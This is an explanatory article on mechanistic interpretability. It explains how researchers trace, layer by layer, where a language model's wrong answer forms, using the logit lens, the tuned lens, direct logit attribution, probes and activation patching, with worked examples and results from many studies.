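# Tracing layer by layer where a language model's answer goes wrong

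## How a model builds an answer, and what "where it went wrong" can mean

Layer-by-layer tracing is a set of methods for looking inside a language model while it computes an answer. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and it computes each prediction in a fixed series of steps called layers. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record the numbers it holds after each layer. Researchers use these intermediate results to find the layer at which a wrong answer starts to score higher than the right one. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output.

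Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Sydney". The capital is Canberra; Sydney is the largest city. Real models make this kind of mistake. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reprints a response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in, the model writes midway through that Sydney "is the capital", then places the opera house in Petersham.

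### From text to a score for every token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, picture the whole computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

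A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every position it may read, then adds a weighted mix of the information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, expanding the vector, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking it back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. In a rough picture of the Australia prompt, MLP blocks retrieve facts about the country at the word "Australia" and attention carries some of them forward to "is".

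Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the hidden state that enters layer l and F_l is everything the layer adds. (The shorthand leaves out the other positions, which attention also reads.) Applying the rule over and over, for a model with L layers, gives

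h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

so the last hidden state is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made popular the view of it as a shared channel that all the components read from and write to. Tracing depends on this design. A hidden state from layer 12 has the same size as one from the last layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from feeding it into the model's output step early. Whether the result makes sense is a separate matter, because a later layer can add a vector that cancels what an earlier one wrote.

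The output step begins with a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, a fixed table with one column for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Norm(h_L) W_U

Each entry of z is a logit, the raw score of one token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

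p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the token "the" has a logit of 15, "Sydney" 14 and "Canberra" 13, and all other tokens have much lower logits. The softmax gives these three about 67%, 24% and 9%. To compare only the two cities, we can take the softmax over their two logits, which gives Sydney 73% and Canberra 27%. This restricted softmax keeps the ratio between their probabilities, because the shared denominator cancels out. For the same reason, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The margin is this difference, taken as the right answer minus the strongest wrong answer, so here it is 13 − 14 = −1.

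The restriction hides how the two tokens rank against all the others. If their logits were 2 and 1, with thousands of other tokens scoring above them, Sydney would still get 73%. A plot of two options in the early layers can therefore look like a close contest when neither token is near the top.

The result also depends on which tokens a researcher counts. Many tokenizers treat a word with a leading space or a capital letter as a separate token, so comparing only "yes" with "no" can miss part of the probability. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) sums over these variants at every layer, and over Chinese equivalents for the Qwen model. When an answer takes several tokens, studies often score only the first.

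### One position, one token

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "Australia" cannot depend on the word "is" that follows it. The model computes a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the last position of the prompt supplies the next token of the reply. That position is also the only one that can draw on the entire prompt. Most traces therefore use the last column of the grid. In a chat model, that column often belongs to a formatting marker placed after the user's words.

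Other columns are useful for finding where information used in the answer came from. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their readout, Texas was among the top five words from layer 6 at the word "Dallas", but only from layer 23 at the last position.

One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model then appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next. A trace covers one pass, and therefore one token. If a chat model opens its reply with "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a trace taken at the end of the user's question explains only the word "The". Researchers get around this by wording prompts so that the answer has to come next. Tracing an error is harder when the model writes out its reasoning first. In the opera house example, the model called Sydney the capital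 many passes before it answered Petersham, so a trace of the final answer would start after that mistake.

How much this matters depends on the task. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to think step by step and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then used lenses, which are methods that turn a middle-layer hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, to check whether the answer already ranked first in some hidden state before the model had written any reasoning. It did for 89% to 92% of questions that needed one fact, depending on the lens, but for only 5% to 7% of puzzles about putting objects in order. A trace of the prompt can therefore show a factual answer forming, but for the puzzles it would usually find no answer to follow.

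### Some measures the traces rely on

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

It is zero when the two agree and grows when q assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under p. If the last layer splits its probability 73 to 27 between Sydney and Canberra, a middle layer at 50–50 is about 0.16 bits away, and one at 10–90 is about 1.6 bits away. Swapping p and q generally changes the number, so careful researchers state which comes first.

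A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, usually with a separate probe for each layer, and test them on examples held back from training.

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) used it to test whether a model's confidence in a wrong reply shows that the model could still pick the right answer from a list. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

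### Three meanings of "where"

Someone who asks at which layer the model went wrong could mean at least three things, and papers do not always distinguish them. Suppose a model with 32 layers answers "Sydney" when the correct answer is "Canberra". A probe trained on many such questions can predict the wrong answer from layer 10 onward. A lens ranks "Sydney" first among all tokens from layer 22 onward. If a researcher copies in the last position's hidden state from a run in which the model answers "Canberra", the answer changes when the copy is made at layer 17 or later, but not before. The error is therefore at layer 10, 17 or 22, depending on what the question meant.

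When a trained reader can decode the answer from a layer, the information is present there in a form the reader can extract, but later layers may not extract it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting hidden states into features, which are directions that a second network had learned to pick out. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped the model's output in 6% of cases, compared with up to 27% for features that both the probe and the model relied on.

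The layer at which a lens first ranks Sydney on top is a stricter measure, because the answer must appear in the model's own vocabulary and rank above every other token. That layer also depends on the lens. On the Dallas questions and others like them, one lens showed the state (Texas, for Dallas) at the position of the city's name from about layer 7, while another showed it only from layer 22 in the same model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a gap of six layers between two lenses.

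Sometimes the wrong answer leads at every layer, so there is no layer at which it overtakes the right one. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) compiled 42 questions much like the Sydney one, each setting a capital against the largest city of the same country or US state (Springfield against Chicago, for Illinois). In OLMo-2 13B, the readout leaned towards the largest city in the middle layers and the capital in later ones. In Llama-3.1 405B, it favoured the capital throughout. In GPT-2, the smallest model, it favoured the largest city throughout.

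"Where it went wrong" can also mean the layers at which changing the hidden state changes the answer. Finding these layers is the only one of the three approaches that tests whether the model uses the information present, and the result is normally a range of layers at a particular position. Zahedi and colleagues asked the same capital question about Oakland, California, and copied single hidden states from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the hidden state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 and did nothing from layer 25. At the last position, the pattern was reversed. The lens showed Texas at both positions, but the answer barely depended on it by the last one. When the researchers replaced only the part of the hidden state that read as one US state with the part for another, the answer changed to the new state's capital in 92% of trials at the city's name and in at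 most 8% at the last position.

Rana has the closest evidence on actual wrong answers, from four open models and 2,256 questions about countries, cities, languages and sports. In the layer before the answer became clearly readable, comparing the hidden state with average hidden states already identified the answer the model would give 28% to 35% of the time, against 6% to 8% by chance. Pushing the hidden state towards the right answer at or before that depth corrected at most 1% of mistakes, while the same kind of push near the end of the network corrected 83% to 97%. Some of that late success comes more easily because few layers remain to undo the change, and a large late push may insert the answer directly.

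The gap can be much wider. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model, talk with partners whose differing levels of expertise were never stated. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing, but was close to guessing by layer 40. Transplanting the difference between two partners at layer 8 had almost no effect on the last layer (0.01 on a scale where 1 is full effect), while doing so at layer 36 had an effect of 0.86. The exact figures deserve some caution because the study used one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and measured the effect with a probe. However, comparing the final hidden states without a probe placed the change in the same part of the network.

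A hidden state can also affect the answer in layers where probes recover little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count objects. In its middle layers, probes could recover little of the count, yet copying the hidden state at one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's count from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes at the objects were over 90% accurate, but the copying had no effect. If language models behave similarly, searching only the layers where a probe does well could miss the layers that affect the answer.

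These readings don't record what the model believed along the way, so they can't show that it "thought of Canberra, then changed its mind". Each layer is an intermediate step in a calculation, and a hidden state can carry traces of both cities at once. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, and Belrose and colleagues point out that through most of the network it consistently gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. A rational person's beliefs should not drift in a direction that an onlooker can predict, but anyone who knew the lens's bias could make money betting against it. Their trained alternative, the tuned lens, has much less of this bias, though it is still only one way of reading the hidden state. "The model prefers Sydney at layer 20" therefore means only that one readout of the hidden state at that layer scores Sydney above Canberra.

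## Reading middle layers with the model's own output matrix: the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn a middle-layer hidden state into words. It takes the hidden state after layer l and puts it straight through the model's output step, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(h_l) W_U)

Norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. The method needs no training and adds only one matrix multiplication per layer to an ordinary run. It gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can follow the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" from the first layer to the last. *PatchLens* describes the readout as the token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. This description is accurate only when the layer already stores information in the form the output step needs, and in many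 models the early and middle layers do not.

### Setting the later updates to zero

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, we can write the model's real logits starting from any layer we like:

z = Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))) W_U

Belrose and colleagues obtain the logit lens by setting every F term to zero. In a 32-layer model read at layer 20, this discards the updates from the last twelve layers, so the readout matches the final answer only if those updates do little to the ranking. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the unembedding matrix normally receives hidden states that include that vector, but the lens omits it. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the lens as a special case of an expansion that generalises the Taylor series, with the discarded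 computation as an explicit remainder.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*. The post applied it to a 48-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2, using text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The lens often gave nonsense at the first layers, words of the right grammatical type somewhat later, and then sensible guesses that the remaining layers refined. After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" before it reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma (the real text has "billion"). The model's final choice usually ranked high by the middle layers.

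The token at the position being read, however, disappeared from the readout almost immediately. After a single layer, the readout was closer to the model's final output than to the input. One test passage used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word in some form to copy it, so a low rank in the lens is weak evidence that information is missing.

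The method's success is a little surprising, because another network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its hidden state at every layer, and the lens would print gibberish. The post gives two reasons why trained models tend not to rotate their hidden states this way. A layer that adds to its input leaves directions unchanged unless training favours changing them, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary on a 2026 study discussed below, suggests a third reason. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the concept "basketball" before it is clear that the text will involve a sport. In some texts "basketball" is also the next word, so if the model uses one direction for the concept everywhere, that direction should partly align with the one that produces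 the word.

### A worked example, and which layer did it

Suppose the model has three layers and each hidden state has only two numbers. We ignore normalisation for now. Canberra's column in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0) and Sydney's is (0, 1), so the first number in a hidden state is Canberra's logit and the second is Sydney's.

| After layer | Hidden state | Margin | Canberra's two-way probability | Added by this layer | Effect on margin |
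|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | +0.2 | 0.55 | – | – |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | +0.4 | 0.60 | (0.7, 0.5) | +0.2 |
| 3 | (1.4, 2.6) | −1.2 | 0.23 | (0.2, 1.8) | −1.6 |

Canberra leads after the first two layers and Sydney after the third. Subtracting each hidden state from the next shows what each layer added, and the third layer's update lowered Canberra's logit margin over Sydney by 1.6. The update raised Canberra's logit slightly, but Canberra's probability still fell from 0.60 to 0.23 because Sydney's logit rose far more. The probability curve alone might wrongly suggest that layer 3 suppressed the right answer.

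Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. If w_v is the unembedding column of token v, the direct contribution of a layer to that token's logit is

F_l(h_l) · w_v

and, ignoring normalisation, these contributions and the starting vector's own add up to the final logit. To split the margin instead, we use the difference between the two columns, here (1, −1), which gives 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6 for layer 3. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the same sum with the attention and MLP blocks as separate terms, then divides attention by head (one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention block) and by the position each head read from. At that level of detail, a researcher can calculate how much of Sydney's score a particular head carried over from the word "Australia".

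Many recent models normalise the hidden state by dividing it by its root mean square, which makes margins harder to compare across layers. If we do this at each layer of the example, the margins become +0.49, +0.39 and −0.57. The same city still leads at each layer, because the division scales both logits by the same factor. But layer 2 now appears to weaken Canberra's lead, although its update favoured Canberra. Changes in a margin's size between layers are therefore less reliable than changes in its sign. Using the last layer's divisor at every layer removes this distortion in size.

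Attribution also has a larger limitation: it counts only what a component writes directly towards the output. A head that causes a later layer to produce "Sydney" gets no credit for it. In the model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a second problem in a small four-layer model, where later components erase vectors that earlier ones wrote. Attribution then shows two large contributions with opposite signs, although the erased vector never reached the output. In our example, we can safely conclude that layer 3 wrote the vector that put Sydney ahead, but the cause of that update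 may lie in an earlier layer or at another word.

### Where the readout breaks

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2, but by 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it extracted little useful information from GPT-Neo, a family of similar open models. Including the model's last layer in the readout helped only somewhat.

Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias in 2023. They averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other. With a bias this large, the lens can favour one token over another on every prompt. If it favours "Sydney" at layer 15, that token may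 rank first there even on questions unrelated to Australia. A researcher can check for this by running the lens on unrelated prompts.

Common tokens can also make the lens look more successful at early layers than it is. The 2026 LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* measured how highly the lens ranked the token that GPT-2 small eventually chose. At the first layer, the median rank was 43 out of roughly 50,000, but mostly because the lens favoured tokens that are common in any text. The model's output step includes a fixed bias term that correlates with how common each token is (0.66), and subtracting it worsened the median rank to 910.

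Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top choice was often the input token in more than half the layers. At the end of "The capital of Australia is", such a readout would give "is". GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern, so learning to read the lens on one model can mislead someone on another.

One reason for these failures is that the coordinates drift between layers. Suppose layer 2 in the worked example kept Canberra's score in the second number and Sydney's in the first, and layer 3 swapped them back. No information would be lost, but the lens would show Sydney ahead at layer 2. Drift in real models is less tidy than this swap. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states (how their numbers vary together) across the layers of Pythia 12B, and found that it was less similar the further apart two layers were. The covariance also often changed sharply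 at the last layer, which is the layer the unembedding matrix is built for.

Hidden states also contain outlier dimensions, a few numbers that vary far more than the others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer on. The final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so one huge number shrinks the influence of everything else. Adding a third number of 50 to the state (1.2, 0.8) cuts Canberra's normalised lead from 0.39 to about 0.01. The ranking over the whole vocabulary then depends mostly on how each token's column weights the outlier, which has little to do with the question.

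How much information the plain logit lens misses varies by model. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, decoding individual components' updates in the middle layers with the unembedding matrix alone was right 5% to 8% of the time. Adding a learned linear map for each layer raised this to 30% to 36%. Much of the information the plain lens misses is still present, which is why researchers use corrections like this one and others based on a layer's average effect on later output.

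### Answers of more than one token

The lens scores single tokens, so its results are harder to interpret when an answer spans several. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", a high score for "Can" fits "Canada" equally well.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show that an answer can often go wrong even after the right first token. They took factual questions on which eight open models had failed to rank the right first token highest, and raised that token's support in the last hidden state to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The replies then began with the right token in 83% to 93% of cases, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%.

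Some concepts have no single token. A model whose tokenizer treats each digit separately has no vocabulary entry for "22", though it may well have a direction for the number. The problem can be worse in some scripts. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its results on Hindi script with the older Llama-2-13B, because the Llama-3 tokenizer splits the characters into bytes and the lens output becomes fragments. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a workaround. It uses a lens only to suggest promising first tokens, completes them into whole phrases and scores each phrase against the hidden state.

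### Why an unexpected word need not be an error

Even when the lens gives a clear result, its top token may be neither the right answer nor a wrong one. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then the word "fleur" to translate. The model correctly answered 花, but its middle layers decoded to the English word "flower", which was not in the prompt. The test used 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, each fit in a single token, and included German and Russian source words.

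In the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, the readout's probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary up to about layer 40. From layer 41 to 70 they were concentrated on a few tokens, and the English word was the most probable. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was the most probable. A researcher who counted every top token other than 花 as a mistake would find some thirty layers of error, even though the model's final answer was correct.

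Wendler and colleagues stop short of saying that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. They interpret the middle layers as representing the concept of a flower, in a form closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because almost 90% of the training text was English. They measured how closely the hidden state lines up with the vocabulary's token vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. This measure stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore points in directions that barely affect the lens, though later layers can still use them.

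*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that similar results in newer models may have a more mundane explanation. English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, which would raise their scores. The lengths do vary in Llama-2-70B, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. Length could affect whether "flower" or 花 scores higher, but it would not explain why the lens picks the English word with the right meaning out of thousands of English words. So at least the meaning seems to be present by the middle of the network.

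The intermediate text that appears in the lens isn't always English. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse models to rewrite words from Malayalam, a language of southern India, in other scripts, and the lens often showed pieces of the word in Latin letters before the target script. They also cite work from 2025 in which Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

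For tracing errors, the margin should therefore compare the right answer with a token that would make the reply wrong. A translation of the right answer is not a competitor to it, and neither is an intermediate step towards it, such as Texas on the way to Austin.

### How the plain lens does on recent models

The plain lens is still useful on newer models, mainly in the later layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. On a two-step question, the lens showed "Mars" and then the answer, "red", in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". They found it informative from roughly layer 62 to layer 92 and call it very useful in practice. Their Jacobian lens recovered more of the intermediate steps, but the plain lens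 stayed closer to the model's actual output through most of the network, which is an advantage when tracking an answer and its alternatives.

The logit lens starts to work at different depths even in models of the same kind. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 40% in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, rising towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, the accuracy was zero until layer 19.

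The lens did worse at finding the layers and positions that hold a model's plans. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two models move through grid mazes and added up the probability that the lens gave to direction words at each point in the models' reasoning. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the total was flat across nearly all layers, so it didn't show which layers to examine. It was slightly more useful for choosing positions. A probe trained on randomly chosen positions predicted the model's next move with 42% accuracy where the lens favoured direction words, compared with 35% at random positions and 25% by chance.

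When the logit lens recovers no concept from an early layer, the cause is often the method itself. The plain lens in effect sets the later layers' updates to zero. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps those layers running but blocks attention, so that the hidden state being read can't draw on other positions. In tests on 18 language models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, iLens recovered more concepts than the plain lens for most models, and generally from earlier layers. However, the later layers also do some computation, so a concept that iLens recovers from layer 10 may have been computed in layer 15.

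Ruscio and Thompson provide the most direct comparison on actual mistakes, using Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often, in the middle layers of a failed answer, the right first token scored higher than up to eight other answers of the same type. With the plain lens, it did so in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, and with a trained linear reader, in 33% to 43%. The rate was 27% to 31% with a separate trained probe and 10% to 15% with a control version that used shuffled labels. The plain lens and the linear reader had similar overall rates, but often on different questions. Of the failures where at least one of them could read the right answer, both could do so in only 36% to 59%. A claim that a model "had" the right answer to a particular question therefore needs evidence from more than one reader.

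The choice of lens may matter less when there are only two possible answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the plain lens with a trained one made little difference on 100 yes-or-no prompts, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

A quick first test for any model is to check that the lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer. It should, because no later updates remain to discard. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study failed this test. Common software normalises the last hidden state before returning it, and they normalised it again. The lens's top token matched the model's real choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The error distorted several of their figures and one of their conclusions.

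## Training a translator for each layer: the tuned lens

The tuned lens places a small trained correction in front of the model's output step, with a separate correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, call each correction a translator, because it converts a hidden state from the coordinates of its own layer into those the output step expects. The translator for layer l consists of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

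TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the plain logit lens, which sets the remaining layers' updates to zero. The vector b_l can supply whatever those layers add on nearly every prompt. The matrix A_l can rotate, stretch or shrink the hidden state, so it can reverse the drift in coordinates between layers and scale down outlier dimensions.

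In the earlier worked example, the hidden state after layer 2 was (1.2, 0.8), with Canberra's score first. Suppose layer 2 stores the scores in the opposite order, as (0.8, 1.2), and layer 3 switches them back. The logit lens gives Canberra a two-way probability of 0.40 and wrongly shows Sydney ahead. A translator whose matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with b_2 = (0, 0), swaps the scores back and returns Canberra's probability to 0.60.

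### Training on the model's own output

Nobody knows in advance how a real model rearranges thousands of numbers between layers, so researchers learn the translators from text. They run the model, record the hidden state after layer l and the final probabilities at each position, and adjust A_l and b_l to minimise

E[ D_KL( p_final ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l) ) ]

where E is the average over all positions. The loss is high when the lens gives a low probability to a token that the model's final output makes likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

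Belrose and colleagues started every translator as the identity and trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Where they could, they used text held back from the model's original training data. A penalty on large weights pulls each translator back towards the identity, as *LatentLens* (2026) explains. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and Belrose and colleagues released trained sets for common models.

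Keeping the model's unembedding matrix makes the translators fairly small. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers, A_l has about 6.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 128 million entries. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix for each layer took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens is trained on the model's own outputs, including its errors, because a tool trained on correct answers can learn to answer the questions itself. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a small nonlinear network to read correct answers from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the network reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, while the model was right only 60% of the time. Some of that gap may be knowledge that the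 model holds but fails to use, and the rest may come from the added network. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to separate the two.

Training the translator on the model's own output removes most of this problem. If the model always answers "Sydney", training does not reward the translator for producing "Canberra". But the translator for layer 10 can still learn to predict results that the model computes only in later layers, because it reads only layer 10 while its training target comes from the last layer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) states that such a lens cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed, which is true of the model as a whole but not of a single layer.

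### What the translators improve

Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens by perplexity, which measures how well a set of probabilities predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It also removed most of the logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. On a sample passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable results before layer 21 of that model, while the logit lens did not.

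These gains are useful, but they are close to what the translators are trained to achieve. A lens that imitates a good predictor should predict well, and one that matches the final output on average should have little bias. The gains show that the translators work as intended, but not that a middle-layer readout matches what the model has computed by that layer.

A translator trained for one layer usually also works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was larger where the covariance of the hidden states differed more between the two layers (the rank correlation between loss and covariance similarity was −0.78). This supports the idea that the coordinates drift gradually. The exception is the point where the outlier dimensions appear. Translators trained on layers after that point did worse on the layers before it than translators trained before it did on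 the layers after.

Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on Meta's LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general web text, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on chat conversations there was no significant difference. A researcher can therefore use the same translators before and after fine-tuning, which rules out a change in the lens as the cause of a change in the readout. However, the evidence covers only one pair of models, and more extensive fine-tuning could alter the hidden states more.

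Translators help less on images. *LatentLens* trained them at image positions in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder and measured the share of readouts that were interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and did worse in the other three. One likely reason is that the item after a piece of an image is usually another piece of the image, so the model's next-word probabilities there are a poor training target.

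### Erasing the directions the lens relies on

A lens can also predict well from features that the model itself does not use. Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to check for this. The method first searches for the direction v in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most. Removing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to the average over many texts, so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. The influence of v is

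σ(v; f) = E[ D_KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) ) ]

where f is the lens and r(h, v) is the hidden state with v removed. The search then looks for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, the researchers remove each direction from the running model at the same layer and measure how far the model's final output moves.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even the least influential directions changed its output slightly.

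This test compares only the size of the effects. A direction could raise the score of "Sydney" in the lens and lower it in the model, and still count as influential in both. Stimulus-response alignment therefore compares which tokens become more or less likely. Belrose and colleagues took the part of a hidden state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the corresponding part from another text, chosen at random. They recorded the change in the lens's probabilities (the stimulus) and in the model's final probabilities (the response), then calculated how similar the two changes were, giving less weight to rare tokens.

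In Pythia 160M, the alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and it rose with depth for both.

### Common words in the early layers

In the first layers, the tuned lens mostly predicts very common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured this in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B by cutting Wikipedia passages at random points and reading the predicted next token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens differed from the model's final prediction. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first in about 10% of early readouts, and nearly all of those changed by the final layer too.

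Words that carry little meaning also ranked first at earlier layers. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that token first ranked top at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". On their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model proposes common words and then revises them. But a translator would produce much the same pattern if the model made no guess at all. When a hidden state contains nothing useful about the next token, the readout that minimises the loss is simply the average of the model's final outputs over all text:

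q(v) = E[ p_final(v) ]

Common words rank highest in that average. The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the lens software from FAR and EleutherAI, describes the readout as the best prediction that can be made from the hidden state, which fits this second account better. A steady improvement with depth also doesn't show that the model is revising a guess. An image classifier may detect edges first, then eyes, then faces. Translators trained on its layers would predict the label better with depth, even though the early layers are detecting edges, not guessing the label.

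Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways whether the lens itself causes the pattern. First, they found that the lens gave common tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the final layer did. This rules out an exaggerated preference for common words, but the average in the formula above would pass the same check. For the second, more informative check, they retrained the translators for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. If the cut removed nearly all the pressure to predict "the", a translator that relied on averages alone should have ranked it much lower. So the early hidden states probably give common words some support.

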